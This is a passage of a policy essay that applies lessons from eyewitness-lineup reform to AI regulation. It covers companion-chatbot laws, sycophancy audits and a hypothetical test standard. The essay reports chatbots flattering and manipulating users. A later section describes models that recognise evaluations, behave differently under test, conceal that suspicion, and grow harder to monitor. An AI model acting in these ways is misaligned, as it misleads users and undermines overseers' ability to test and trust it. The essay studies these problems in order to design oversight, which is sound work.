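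American rules concern a narrower product, the companion chatbot, which acts as a friend or partner. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* reports that New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) says the Oregon and Washington laws take effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counted twelve states with such laws by mid-2026 but lists only eleven.

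These laws mostly require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to refer users at risk of suicide to help. California also requires a reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors (Intelligibberish, *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides*, 2026). Oregon and Washington go further and regulate some designs that keep people talking (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

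Developers also have their own policies. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health in three countries, which build on tests for the company's safety framework. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much it changes what people believe and do. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its own framework. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to run deceptive influence campaigns, but these rules don't restrict the companies themselves.

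| Rule | What somebody can measure | Required record | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | No set number; authorities judge distortion and harm case by case | None specific to the ban | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU duties for the most capable models, with the code of practice | A limit on risk that the developer chooses | Risk report on each model for the EU's AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
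| California | Whether disclosures, reminders and crisis referrals appear | Annual report to the state from July 2027 | Private suits for at least $1,000 |
| New York | Whether disclosures and crisis referrals appear | No annual report | Action by the attorney general |
| Oregon and Washington, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus some design features | Annual report in Oregon, as the bill stood in early March | Private suits for damages |
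| Developers' policies | Whatever the developer chooses | Whatever it publishes | Usually none |

Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) covers the rules on private suits in Oregon and Washington, and Intelligibberish's *78 AI Chatbot Bills in 27 States* (2026) covers Oregon's rule on annual reports. None of these rules limits how much an AI system may change what people believe or do.

### Five lessons from lineup reform

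Researchers have adapted the classic memory experiments to AI, as in the 2026 test that reused the stop sign and the yield sign. The five lessons below go further and apply the history of lineup reform to rules for AI developers. They are inferences from that history, not findings by the researchers who measured AI influence.

Rules should first cover things the institution controls. Lineup research became useful to the police when psychologists concentrated on system variables, such as instructions to witnesses. AI developers control their models' instructions, which can greatly affect how the models influence people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could raise or lower belief in the theory, but it raised belief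 much less when the researchers told it to give only accurate information.

An inspector can check whether a product includes such an instruction. The EU ban is much harder to apply, because an authority has to decide whether a technique impaired somebody's decision and made significant harm likely. Judges using the Manson test face a similar problem when they try to work out how suggestion affected a witness.

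A rule has to target something that the institution controls and that affects the outcome. Operators control disclosure, and American chatbot laws rely heavily on it. But people in Cheng's experiment were just as susceptible to sycophancy when they believed the advice came from an AI. Disclosure may still help in other ways, such as reminding a child that the chatbot isn't a person.

Tests also need controls and blind scoring. In Illinois, nobody could separate the effect of the lineup format from the effect of the officer knowing who the suspect was, because the pilot had changed both at once. The sycophancy experiments have a milder version of this problem, since the effect looks larger when a sycophantic chatbot is compared with a disapproving one than with a neutral one. A rule that only requires developers to "test for sycophancy" would let them choose the comparison that suits them.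 The rule should specify the comparison, and the people who score the replies shouldn't know whose model wrote them. Developers can't rely on another model's result either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models differed in persuasiveness and that the same change of instructions affected them differently.

Developers should put a model's first test result on record, just as police should record a witness's initial statement of confidence. A developer who adjusts a model until it passes a test and reports only the last score is like a prosecutor who tells the jury only how certain the witness is by the time of trial. The first score helps outsiders judge whether the adjustments improved the model or only taught it to pass that test.

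Outsiders seldom have such records. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed part of an Anthropic safety report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They worked only from that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. The company removed nothing, and the reviewers expected different terms in future, but a regulator can't base a rule on reviews that the company may block.

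Breaking a rule should have a consequence, but the 1999 guide for police set none. The EU's maximum fines are large, and private suits in California don't depend on a regulator having time to act. Developers' own policies are closer to the 1999 guide. Penalising companies for breaking their published promises would give them a reason to promise less, which is the same problem as in *Henderson*. The law should therefore set a minimum that applies to every developer.

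Finally, somebody must have a duty to revise the rule. North Carolina still requires sequential lineups although the evidence has changed. Texas has to review its model policy every two years. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider once a year whether the Act's list of banned practices needs changing, which is better than no requirement, but a duty only to consider changes is weak. California would need a new bill to change its three-hour reminder, even if an experiment showed that the reminder had no effect.

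### A worked standard for sycophancy

Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require sycophancy audits, using measures like theirs, before a model is released. The following standard is a hypothetical version of that idea, with invented thresholds and penalties.

If a rule limits how often a chatbot may approve of users who behaved badly, testers also need cases in which the user behaved well. Otherwise, a chatbot could pass by disapproving of everyone. Lineup researchers face the same problem of response bias, which is why they need lineups both with and without the culprit.

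| | Agreeable chatbot | Stern chatbot | Discerning chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves when the user was right | 90% | 40% | 88% |
| Approves when the user was wrong | 51% | 10% | 12% |
| d′ | 1.26 | 1.03 | 2.35 |

Only the 51% figure comes from real data. The stern chatbot approves of the fewest users who were wrong, but it is the worst of the three at distinguishing them from users who were right. A standard could therefore require a chatbot to approve at most 15% of the time when the user was wrong and at least 80% of the time when the user was right.

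The test would work as follows:

1. An independent laboratory writes several thousand new descriptions of conflicts. Old Reddit posts won't do, because models may have seen them in training.
2. A panel of ordinary people from several countries judges each one, and the laboratory keeps only cases with near-unanimous verdicts, until it has 1,000 of each kind.
3. Testers put the cases to the chatbot through ordinary customer accounts, so that they test the product people actually use.
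4. Scorers who don't know which company made the chatbot, or what the panel decided, record whether each reply approves of the user.

With 1,000 cases of each kind, chance can move a result by about two percentage points. The laboratory should allow for this, so a chatbot that scores 14.5% against a limit of 15% hasn't clearly passed. To check the scorers, users could rate some conversations using *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire that covers uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In its validation, people rated chatbots built to be sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations higher than others. Differences between commercial products may be much smaller and harder to detect.

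This test measures what the chatbot writes, not how it affects the user. A regulator would also need an occasional trial in which each person uses either the product, a neutral version of it or no chatbot for several weeks. Each group would need roughly 400 people for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size that Ibrahim and colleagues found. The trial should record behaviour as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's effects on the two can be unrelated.

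The log would contain the model's exact version and hidden instructions, the date, every question and reply, and the first score. If the developer changed the model after a failure, the laboratory would retest it on new cases and keep both scores. The developer could comment on the results but not stop their publication.

A new model that failed couldn't go on sale. A developer whose existing product failed would have 30 days to fix it and would then pay 0.01% of its annual turnover per day (€1 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover). If the developer hadn't kept its part of the log, the regulator would treat the test as failed. New Jersey's courts put a similar burden on prosecutors when the questioning of a child was suggestive. The laboratory would have to reconsider the thresholds every six months and publish its reasons.

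The weakest part of this standard is the 15% figure. Researchers have not found the level at which sycophancy starts to do harm, because they have compared strongly sycophantic chatbots with neutral or disapproving ones. A trial that tested several levels in between could give the figure a better basis. Until then, the regulator would have to defend it as a judgment, as legislatures do with speed limits.

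### Where the comparison with eyewitnesses fails

A judge who finds a lineup unfair can keep the identification from the jury, but there is no equivalent remedy once a chatbot has changed what a voter believes. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs in Costello's experiment, but they can only help if someone knows whom to correct. AI rules therefore have to rely more than court rules do on measures taken before release.

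Lineups also have a right answer, even if the police don't know it. Political persuasion may not have one, and a person who changes her mind after hearing good arguments hasn't made an error. Verdicts on personal conflicts fall between the two. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit forum may reflect the norms of a particular group, so the worked standard uses a wider panel and near-unanimous cases.

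Human memory has changed little since 1974, so an old experiment on question wording can still support a rule, but AI models change within months. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o in their experiments, and OpenAI has since replaced it several times. A regulator can keep the test and the reason for it, but has to run the test on every new model.

Data on AI influence is also harder to get. Lawyers could sue for the Illinois pilot's records, but private companies hold chatbot conversations, often with good privacy reasons for not sharing them. These companies know far better than any researcher how people use their products.

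The most unusual difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently from usual, as did the students who knew that Kohnken and Maass's theft was staged. Oversight outside the test is also getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in December 2026, uses pre-release tests to report that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

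A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own scoring linked such suspicion to a concrete choice by the model Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, but that the company gave little indication of how much the choices changed. Testers may also be unable to tell from a model's replies whether it suspects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Using ordinary accounts and realistic questions should make a sycophancy test harder to recognise, but testers would still need to compare the results with a sample of real conversations, which only the developer has.

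### Laboratory evidence now or field evidence later

Kalla's experiment is the best argument for waiting. If eight weeks of quiet persuasion moves people by about one percentage point, laws based on studies of 14-minute paid conversations may address a problem that hardly exists. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that a persuasive chatbot still has to get people's attention, which is difficult, and then change views they already hold, which is even harder. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for ordinary campaigning, which is cheaper but not dramatically so. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further, saying there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. The sequential lineup is also a reason for caution, since legislators wrote it into law based on laboratory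 results that later looked much weaker.

Those who want to act now can reply that outsiders would struggle to find such evidence even if it existed. Campaigns have no reason to publish their methods, and developers hold the chat logs. The existing independent field studies are hard to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants returned for the second survey. Nobody assigned participants to use the chatbot, so people who were becoming unhappy may simply have used it more.

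Eyewitness reformers also know that delay does harm, since innocent people spent years in prison before DNA tests cleared them. No comparable test will identify the users a chatbot has misled.

The more harm a rule would do if it were wrong, the more evidence it needs. Requiring developers to keep test logs, admit independent testers and instruct their models to be accurate costs more than warning a witness that the culprit may not be in the lineup, but it would do little harm even if Kalla's result holds everywhere. The logs would also supply some of the missing field evidence.

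A limit on how persuasive an honest AI may be, by contrast, could stop chatbots from talking people out of conspiracy theories or raising money for charity, so lawmakers should want field evidence before adopting one. A limit on sycophancy falls between these cases. In one trial, three weeks of use produced small effects. The obvious next step is to repeat Kalla's eight-week design with a companion chatbot and people who already talk to one every day.
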